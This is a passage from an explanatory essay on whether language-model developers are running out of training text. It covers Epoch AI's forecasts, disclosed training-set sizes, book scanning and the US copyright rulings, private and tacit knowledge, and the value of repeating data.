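Demand grows so quickly that even a tenfold error in the estimated supply would move the date by only about two and a half years. If demand starts at 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches 100 trillion in mid-2026, 300 trillion in autumn 2027 and 1,000 trillion in early 2029.

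Overtraining brings the date forward. A developer that uses five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter needs √5 (about 2.2) times as much text for the same compute. That is nearly a year's growth in the text used for training, so Epoch AI's date moves to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 needs ten times as much text and would have used up the stock by 2025. Epoch AI calculated that such extreme overtraining could maximise a developer's profits under some assumptions about demand, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

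### The forecast of 2022

In an earlier Epoch AI forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text much sooner, before 2026. Their two methods gave medians in early and mid-2024. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050. They warned that these dates assumed, unrealistically, that existing trends would continue and that nobody would find major ways to learn more from less data.

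The later forecast differs mainly in what counts as good text. In 2022, the researchers assumed that high-quality data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Curated sources are scarce, so the total came to only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models can usefully read the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes increase the 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, close to the new estimate.

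The 2022 projection of demand was accurate, and training sets passed 10 trillion tokens almost exactly when predicted. In spring 2024, Databricks released DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, and Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. Developers did not run out of text, because they could use far more of the web than the researchers had assumed.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 forecast can now be checked the same way, at least for models whose developers publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI's list of models, which runs to August 2025, includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 18 trillion tokens, Meta's Llama 4 at 30 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion. Moonshot AI trained the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens.

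Five technical reports from 2026 give newer figures. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5* (2026), and NVIDIA used 20 trillion, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which were each trained on 22 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used the most of the five, 33 trillion, for V4-Pro.

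The table compares the largest disclosed figures with a training set that starts at 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year.

| Year | Projected tokens | Largest disclosed training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 trillion | 18 trillion (Qwen2.5) |
| 2025 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion (Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 86 trillion | 33 trillion (V4-Pro) |
| 2027 | 207 trillion | – |
| 2028 | 498 trillion | – |

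Disclosed training sets kept up with the projection until 2025, then stopped growing. The shortfall in 2026 is smaller if the projection starts from 10 trillion tokens, as the researchers' own did, because it then reaches only 58 trillion. Combining that starting point with the slowest growth in their 95% interval gives 35 trillion, close to the size of V4-Pro's training set. The growth rate published with Epoch AI's list of models is faster, at 3.7-fold a year, and would have taken Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 205 trillion by 2026.

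From Llama 3 to V4-Pro, the largest disclosed training set grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, open models would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2031 or 2032, at the late end of Epoch AI's interval.

One entry in Epoch AI's list seems to contradict this. It gives 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. But the figure appears to come from an estimate of training compute, since dividing the listed 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six times the model's roughly 5 billion active parameters gives about 160 trillion. Some of that compute may have been used in later stages of training, when a model practises tasks and learns largely from text it has written.

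Token counts also overstate how much human writing developers use. About 10 trillion of the tokens prepared for K2-Horizon are synthetic, so its 22-trillion-token corpus may contain only about 12 trillion tokens of human text. NVIDIA also mixed synthetic text into its 20 trillion tokens. Developers may divide text into tokens differently, so their counts are not strictly comparable. The 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* would be more than 15 trillion if counted by the methods of the models it was compared with.

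### Are open models short of text?

A developer might stop enlarging its training set because it has run out of good text or because it can't afford to process more. The table gives the figures for six recent open models, with compute calculated from active parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
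| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 40 billion | 710 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 55 billion | 360 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion | 24 billion | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on almost as much text as V4-Pro, although Flash has about a quarter as many active parameters. One explanation is that DeepSeek had prepared about 33 trillion good tokens and used nearly all of them to train both models. The K2-Horizon team, by contrast, gave its largest model less text than some of its smaller ones, so a shortage of text can't have limited that model's training.

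Developers seem to have to work harder to find new text. NVIDIA collected fresh computer code from GitHub up to September 2025 and gained 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training set. The GLM-5 team trained a program to find useful knowledge in web pages that other filters had rated as medium or low quality. The team also gathered newer and larger collections of code, which gave it 28% more distinct code tokens than before. More usable text was still available, but much of it was in places that developers had previously passed over.

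Many open training sets draw on the Common Crawl archive, which holds 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40% of those are usable, as Epoch AI assumes for the web in general, the archive contains 13 to 52 trillion tokens worth training on. Recent training sets of 28 to 36 trillion tokens fall in the middle of that range. A developer that relies on Common Crawl may therefore be close to using all the archive's usable text once, well before anyone exhausts the indexed web.

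### The undisclosed training sets

The companies with the strongest models publish much less. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their trend because the models' developers had not said how much text they used. They instead inferred from compute that compute-optimal training at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used about 13 trillion tokens.

The same method gives a range of possible figures for the largest recent runs, which the table shows at three levels of compute: 10²⁶ FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach; 5 × 10²⁶, the estimate for Grok 4; and 9.4 × 10²⁶, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The last column assumes V4-Pro's ratio of 670 tokens per active parameter.

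| Compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal | Overtrained 5 times | At V4-Pro's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 106 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 236 trillion |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 56 trillion | 125 trillion | 324 trillion |

OpenAI would have used less text than the 86 trillion tokens projected for 2026 if it trained GPT-6 Astra compute-optimally, and more if it overtrained the model fivefold. At V4-Pro's ratio, it would already have used the entire effective stock. That is unlikely, partly because estimates of total compute include the later stages of training, which use little public text, but no published figure rules it out.

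Compute is growing at close to the forecast rate. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year from 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2029, about a year after the forecast's median date. Epoch AI calculated that models overtrained by a factor of five would exhaust the stock of public text at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest run would reach in late 2027, as forecast.

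Demand for text is therefore lower than projected among open models, and may or may not match the projection among the leading closed ones. Even open models can seldom be checked fully because, as *K2-Horizon* points out, developers who release a model's parameters rarely release its training data. The K2-Horizon team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, so outsiders can examine that data directly.

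### "Peak data"

Some prominent figures in AI have said that public text has already run out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that AI companies had used up practically all human knowledge for training in 2024.

Taken literally, these statements were wrong. The largest disclosed training set at the time was 18 trillion tokens, about 3.5% of the text on the indexed web and 6% of Epoch AI's effective stock. Leading companies may have used several times as much, but compute-optimal training at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have required only 41 trillion tokens. None of these figures includes private text, unscanned books, or most sound and video.

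The statements are more plausible if they refer only to text that is easy to get and clearly good. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers had passed that amount by the end of 2024. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of about 3% a year in high-quality human text and a roughly fourfold yearly increase in training data. It concludes that developers have already exhausted high-quality data, but its sources for this include Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, which Epoch AI's researchers have since revised.

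Those who disagree with "peak data" point to text that companies have not yet used. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, most of it closed to search engines. Adding both would raise the total to about 3 quadrillion but delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The researchers doubt that companies could use much of this text, because it is private, often of low quality, and divided among competitors. They also estimated that images and video contain too few tokens to prevent a shortage.

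The supply of public text also depends on people continuing to write. *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. She hoped volunteers would still have reasons to contribute as cheap machine-made content spread across the internet, and thought AI companies should share this concern.

### Progress without more text

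Running out of new public text would not necessarily stop models from improving. Sutskever and Musk both expected progress to continue by other means, including synthetic data. But Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's forecast, told O'Brien in 2024 that the shortage was "a serious bottleneck", because making models larger and training them on more data had probably improved them more than anything else. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto replied that developers do not necessarily need ever larger models, since they can also train models for particular tasks.

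A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs shows what a fixed supply of text would do:

error = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ + E

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A, B, α and β are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. If D stops growing, the middle term stays the same, but developers can still reduce the first term by adding parameters. This is the opposite of overtraining, and it produces models that are more expensive to run. Using this formula with D fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI calculated that larger models could bring as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in compute would if text were unlimited. After that, the gains from adding parameters would level off.

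Developers can also train models to learn more from the same text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.3. Nobody knows how much of this comes from using data more efficiently, but the researchers think gains in data efficiency could make up for a shortage of text.

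Wu and colleagues tested one such method, which keeps many of a model's possible connections switched off during training and regularly changes which ones are on. In 500 training runs on limited text, with up to 16 passes over it, the method made repeated text more useful. At the best settings, the models matched ordinary ones with an eighth to a tenth of the compute. But none of the runs used more than 2.6 billion distinct tokens, which is less than a ten-thousandth of V4-Pro's training set.

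Open models have kept improving even though their training sets have not grown since 2025. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training stage, slightly fewer than Kimi K2 16 months earlier and less than half as many as V4-Pro. In its developers' comparison with four other recent open models, it came first or second on most tests of coding and of using software tools to carry out tasks. They credit synthetic data, practice on tasks with checkable results, and changes to the model's design. It did worst on expert-level science questions.

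Few forecasters have expected a shortage of text to stop AI progress. Some Epoch AI staff, polled in 2022, gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% chance that insufficient data would halt the growth of AI systems. By 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to find ways round the shortage, because they still spent far more on computing than on data and could shift money to data.

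## Which knowledge lies beyond the data that companies can collect?

Epoch AI's forecast covers public text on the web. Companies have a harder time collecting private messages, paywalled articles and unscanned books. People also know a great deal that they have never written down, including some things they could not write down.

### Unscanned books and archives

Google has probably scanned more books than anyone else. Its blog post *15 years of Google Books* (2019) gives a total of more than 40 million, in over 400 languages. That is about 31% of the 130 million books Google counted in 2010, or less if some scans are duplicates. At 125,000 tokens each, the other 90 million would contain about 11 trillion tokens, a third as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

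Archives have digitised a smaller share of their holdings. The US National Archives holds more than 13 billion pages and planned to have 500 million of them, less than 4%, online by September 2026. In Europeana's *ENUMERATE Core Survey 4* (2017), European museums, libraries and archives reported having digitised 22% of their collections on average.

At 250 words a page, the paper in the US National Archives would contain about 4 trillion tokens, a quarter as many as all the world's books. Many archive documents exist in only one copy. The parish history's date for the cracked bell probably came from the churchwardens' accounts. If nobody has photographed those accounts, the only other source is one of the 200 printed copies of the history. Even after someone photographs old handwriting, a person or a program still has to transcribe it.

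### Buying books by the million

AI companies have started to scan printed books themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic did it. In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages into searchable files and threw the paper away.

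Anthropic called this Project Panama. In the *Washington Post*, Price (2026) quotes an internal planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

Anthropic intended to keep every file forever, but used only a fraction of the scanned books to train any one model. Even two million books contain about 250 billion tokens, less than 1% of V4-Pro's training set. Anthropic valued books because they were accurate, well organised and well written, and had concluded that they were the most cost-effective way to make a first-rate model.

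The Chinese trade-press article *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, from TMTPost, says that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on used books and that a contractor proposed to scan 500,000 to 2 million of them in about six months. At the faster rate, one such operation would take more than 22 years to scan the 90 million books that Google has not scanned.

Amazon does the same thing. For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in a book that they suspected an AI company would buy. The book ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scan huge shipments of books. They scan each book's barcode first. In a passage quoted by FlowingData, booksellers say that the very large orders never include rare books without an ISBN, the serial number that publishers give to a book, and suggest that AI companies are working through the list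 of ISBNs.

If the booksellers are right, the buyers will miss most old editions. Publishers began using ISBNs only around 1970, so a parish history from 1893 has none unless someone has reprinted it since.

Other reports are less certain. In *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, a Dutch antiquarian bookseller showed Sataua (2026) an email from a company called 2077AI requesting 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, for delivery to China. The email did not mention AI, and the company did not answer questions about it. Anthropic told Sataua that it does not buy or destroy rare books. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a book database company, offered to find printed books for AI companies and promoted them as free of AI-written text. According to 404 Media, ISBNdb then removed the offer, called it a test of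 market interest and denied ever buying or scanning a book for AI training.

### What American courts have decided

Copyright still protects most books published in recent decades. In the United States, the main legal question is whether training a model on them counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

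In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup treated storing books and training on them as separate uses. He ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one and had not distributed the digital copies. But Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million other books from pirate sites, and he ruled that it had no right to keep those in a permanent library.

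Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users any copies, so he did not have to decide whether that would be legal. A model has too little capacity to memorise its whole training set, but it could memorise some books, particularly those it was trained on many times.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright case and notes that several people have appealed.

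Licences can be much cheaper. A publishing executive quoted by TMTPost says AI companies offer only about $10 a book for permanent training rights, a price he considers unattractive. If the owners of all 130 million books accepted it, the licences would cost $1.3 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's settlement. Many would refuse, and for older books it is often hard to find out who owns the rights.

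Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. He found that the authors had not shown enough evidence of harm to their market, but he also wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

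The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the AI company, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to develop a legal search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

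The ruling may have little bearing on chatbots. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out that ROSS's tool did not generate text and competed more directly with its source than chatbots do with books. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. If copyright covers short statements of the law, it may also restrict other factual summaries.

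A bigger decision is due in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing roughly a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September, the Authors Guild (2026) and other plaintiffs asked him to rule without a trial that the companies had infringed authors' copyrights. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Publishers' and writers' groups mostly support the plaintiffs. The American Library Association supports OpenAI, as does Kevin Kelly, who in 2006 estimated the size of the world's published works. Google also faces a new suit over its Gemini models, in which Hachette, Elsevier and other plaintiffs allege that publishers had let Google use their books only for limited purposes such as Google Books.

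These rulings apply only in the United States. Japan allows most copying for data analysis, while European Union law allows it for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out.

### Paywalls, blocked crawlers and small languages

Copyright owners can also keep their work off the open web. *The State of OA* (Piwowar, Priem and colleagues, 2018) estimated that at least 28% of scholarly articles, or about 19 million, were free to read. That leaves some 48 million behind paywalls. At 5,000 words each, they would contain about 300 billion tokens, roughly 1% of V4-Pro's training set. AI companies can buy access, and some have already done so from Wiley and Taylor & Francis.

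Many website owners now ask AI companies not to copy their pages. They can do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, should leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that, in a single year, owners had used robots.txt to put about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training set, off limits. The share was 28% among the most important and actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

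A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so these shares measure what owners want rather than what companies have lost. Actual blocking has become more common since then. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Companies and Common Crawl still have the copies they made earlier, so blocking mainly affects new pages. It can also stop a model from looking those pages up.

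Most of the world's languages have hardly any digital text to collect. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages by how much digital data they had. It put 2,191 of them, or 88%, in the lowest group, which has almost none. About 1.2 billion people speak those languages. A company can translate English text into them, but the translations will cover only what English speakers wrote about.

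### Private messages

Private messages and closed social media platforms hold far more text than all these sources together. The table uses the estimates above, plus Villalobos and colleagues' estimates for platforms and messaging apps.

| Text | Tokens | Relative to V4-Pro's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Paywalled articles | 0.3 trillion | 0.01 |
| US National Archives, on paper | 4 trillion | 0.1 |
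| Books Google has not scanned | 11 trillion | 0.3 |
| Closed social media platforms | 1,000 trillion | 30 |
| Messaging apps | 1,000 trillion | 30 |

Villalobos and colleagues say that training on this text would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it to be used this way, and would probably lead to lawsuits. A model might also repeat a private message to a stranger.

Looking messages up instead of training on them avoids much of this problem. An assistant can search a person's mailbox to answer their question, and the mail provider can enforce the same permissions as before. Businesses often use this arrangement for their documents. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. The model can then use each firm's documents for that firm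 without absorbing them.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

Public writing may become scarcer as people turn to chatbots. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, where others answered them in public, and AI developers have trained models on these questions and answers. Huxiu's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, and fewer than 50,000 a month two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

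Some of that fall came before ChatGPT. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) separates the effect of AI by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to the other sites.

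The people who answer questions have been leaving too. Huxiu cites a study that followed 24,304 active contributors for 17 months after ChatGPT's release and found that the most skilled and respected were more likely to leave. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%.

Many new questions on the site repeated old ones, so a drop in questions does not necessarily mean less knowledge there. But old answers do not cover software released last month. Programmers now discuss that software's faults with chatbots, so the record of faults and fixes ends up in AI companies' private logs. A company may be able to train on its own logs if its users allow it, but nobody else can.

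Microsoft staff saw the same danger for the web in general. *AI Is Creating "Doom Loops" All Over the Economy* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an internal document from the *New York Times* lawsuit in which they warned that the company's use of web content had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both the web and Microsoft's own models. Chatbots summarise articles without sending readers to the sites that paid for them, so those sites have less money to produce new ones.

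### Lost works and unwritten languages

Companies cannot collect what has been lost. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. More recent works have also been lost. David Pierce's *The Survival of American Silent Feature Films* (2013) found that 70% of nearly 11,000 films were lost and only 14% survived complete in their original format.

Works that exist in many copies are more likely to survive. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 68% of medieval European tales still exist, but only 9% of the manuscripts that contained them. The estimates are based on how many tales survive in one manuscript, two manuscripts and so on, using a method adapted from one that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not seen.

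Some communities have never written their knowledge down. Ethnologue, a language catalogue, lists about 7,000 living languages, of which about 3,000 are probably unwritten. Speakers of these languages often know things that nobody else does. *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (Cámara-Leret and Bascompte, 2021) compares 12,495 medicinal uses of plants from three regions. In each region, at least 73% of the uses were known in only one language. Researchers had recorded these uses by interviewing people, which is still possible wherever speakers are alive and willing to talk.

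### Tacit knowledge

Interviews do not capture everything that people know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but they cannot explain how they do it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

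His best-known example is the bicycle. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that cyclists keep their balance by turning towards the side on which they are falling. For a given lean, the turn must be sharper at low speed. In modern notation, the radius of the turn is

r = v² ÷ (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres a second has to follow a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is about 116 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help them ride.

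The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The first kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could put into words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that anyone needs to hear it. In the early 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from published articles alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built one. For instance, one wire had to be very short, but the early builders had not known that its length mattered.

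Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, lies in the body. Collins thought that machines could in principle acquire it, since it depends on physical processes that engineers can reproduce. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires knowing when a driver will give way, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi and changes over time. Collins argued that people can learn this only by living among those who know it, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could learn it that way.

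### Local knowledge

Knowledge can also be hard to collect because it is scattered and quickly goes out of date. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, spread among people who each know only a few. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. The shipper could easily tell someone that a certain boat has room on Thursday, but that information would be useless by Friday.

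Hayek concluded that no central planner could gather all this knowledge in time to use it. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up and manufacturers use less, though most of them never learn why the price rose.

Training is a poor way to absorb such facts, because they change faster than companies train new models. Looking them up works better if someone puts them online. For example, if a shipping company publishes its free cargo space every hour, any model that can read the page can use that information. But people will often keep such facts to themselves because, like the shipper, they earn a living from knowing what others do not.

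### Inferring what nobody wrote

Some people conclude that tacit knowledge limits what AI can learn. They reason that if people cannot put a skill into words, no text contains it, and a model trained on text cannot learn it.

A model can infer a lot that people don't spell out. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", though few could state the rule. A model learns the correct order from the millions of sentences that follow it. In the same way, it can learn how a polite refusal sounds or what an experienced doctor asks first.

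Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. They further trained a language model on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a number. The training data never named the place, but the model could then identify it as Paris and answer questions about it. Smaller models did worse, and this inference was unreliable when the hidden pattern was complicated.

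Collins himself provided evidence that language carries a great deal of expertise. After years of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered technical questions about their field, although he had never worked in it and could not build a detector. According to *Sociologist fools physics judges* (Giles, 2006), nine physicists compared his answers with a real specialist's. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the specialist.

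Models have a similar limitation. They can infer patterns that leave traces in text, as most habits of speech and judgement do, but the pressure of a potter's thumbs leaves very few traces. Machines can learn some physical skills without text, though. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a program learned to balance and steer a simulated bicycle by trial and error, without being given Polanyi's rule.

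### Recording people at work

AI companies now pay people to produce records of work that was never on the web. Forethought mentions OpenAI's Project Mercury, which has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for AI. Finished spreadsheets were already available, but a screen recording also shows the order in which the banker built the spreadsheet and what the banker tried and deleted.

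Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job. The US government's standard list has 867 occupations, so covering them all would take 867,000 people, about 0.5% of the American workforce. Skills specific to one person's role would take longer to learn, because a model would have to follow that person at work, as an apprentice does.

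The estimate assumes that future models will need no more examples than a person does. Current models need vastly more, and Forethought accepts that with today's methods each job might require millions of recorded examples, which would take years to collect. It expects AI systems to discover much better ways of learning, and argues that these would work for physical tasks as well as computer tasks, much as the transformer design was first built for text but also works for images and sound. Without those discoveries, recording will help with the most common and best-paid jobs long before it covers the rest.

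Such recordings are best suited to Collins's first kind of tacit knowledge. A camera in one of the laser laboratories would have recorded the short wire even if no one thought it worth mentioning. With enough recordings of working and failed lasers, a model could learn that the wire's length mattered. Secrets are different because their owners can refuse to record them.

Cameras capture only part of a physical skill. Video shows where a potter's hands go but not how hard they press, so companies would need sensors in gloves or tools as well. Even then, a robot with hands unlike the potter's would have to practise to adapt what it had learned.

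Collective knowledge is the hardest to record. Collins was probably too pessimistic about how much of a community's habits a machine could learn from outside, since enough footage of Delhi traffic could teach a model how drivers there behaved last year. But those habits keep changing, so companies would have to keep recording. Models may also learn some of this knowledge by working alongside people, if their developers keep training them on the results.

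Employers may be a greater obstacle than the technology. A company that competes on what its staff know has little reason to give that knowledge to an AI company that also serves its competitors. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay more than the knowledge is worth to the firm, or train a separate model for that firm's use alone. It concedes that employees might resist training their replacements, and that firms might not trust the AI company to keep its promise. It expects most firms in competitive industries to agree eventually, once a rival has. Under exclusive deals, each firm's knowledge would stay in its own model, so no single model would absorb it all.

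## How much more can be learned by reading the same text again?

Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of new text, but developers can train a model on the same text several times. Until a few years ago, most developers trained their large language models on each text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating text.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much language models learn from reading the same text repeatedly. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters on limited amounts of web text, which some models read hundreds of times. One of the largest read 44 billion tokens four times. Its error on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once.

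### The value of another pass

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass is worth slightly less than the one before, by a constant proportion. If a model reads U unique tokens and then repeats them R times, the benefit is the same as from reading this many new tokens once:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* sets how fast the value fades. The best fit was about 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. Four passes are one reading and three repeats, so R is 3 and the effective data is

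U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))) ≈ 3.7 × U

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training for 16 passes takes 16 times the compute of a single pass but gives about 10.6 times the benefit. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens four times, the benefit under the formula would have equalled that of about 123 trillion tokens of new text. Epoch AI caps the benefit of repetition at fivefold, which corresponds to between five and six passes.

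The value of R* is much less certain than the formula suggests. Wu and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own ordinary models and got 4.4. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, got about 31. All three teams used text from the same web collection, yet their estimates of the most that repetition can ever give range from 5 to 32 times the unique text. The estimates differ far less for the first few passes, since four passes are worth between 3.2 and 3.9 times the unique text, whichever value is right.

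Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with new text directly instead of fitting a formula. For each model size, they measured the error after one pass through various amounts of text, then used those results to find how much new text would have worked as well as the repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives a figure of about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong used none of the usual safeguards against overfitting, which may explain part of the difference.

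### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting other text. Suppose a model reads the parish history so often that it gives 1814 a probability of 99% after the words "the bell cracked in the frost of". That lowers its error on the parish history. But if a history of another parish continues the same words with 1838, the model may now give that year a probability of 0.01%, down from 1%, which would double its error on that token from 4.6 to 9.2.

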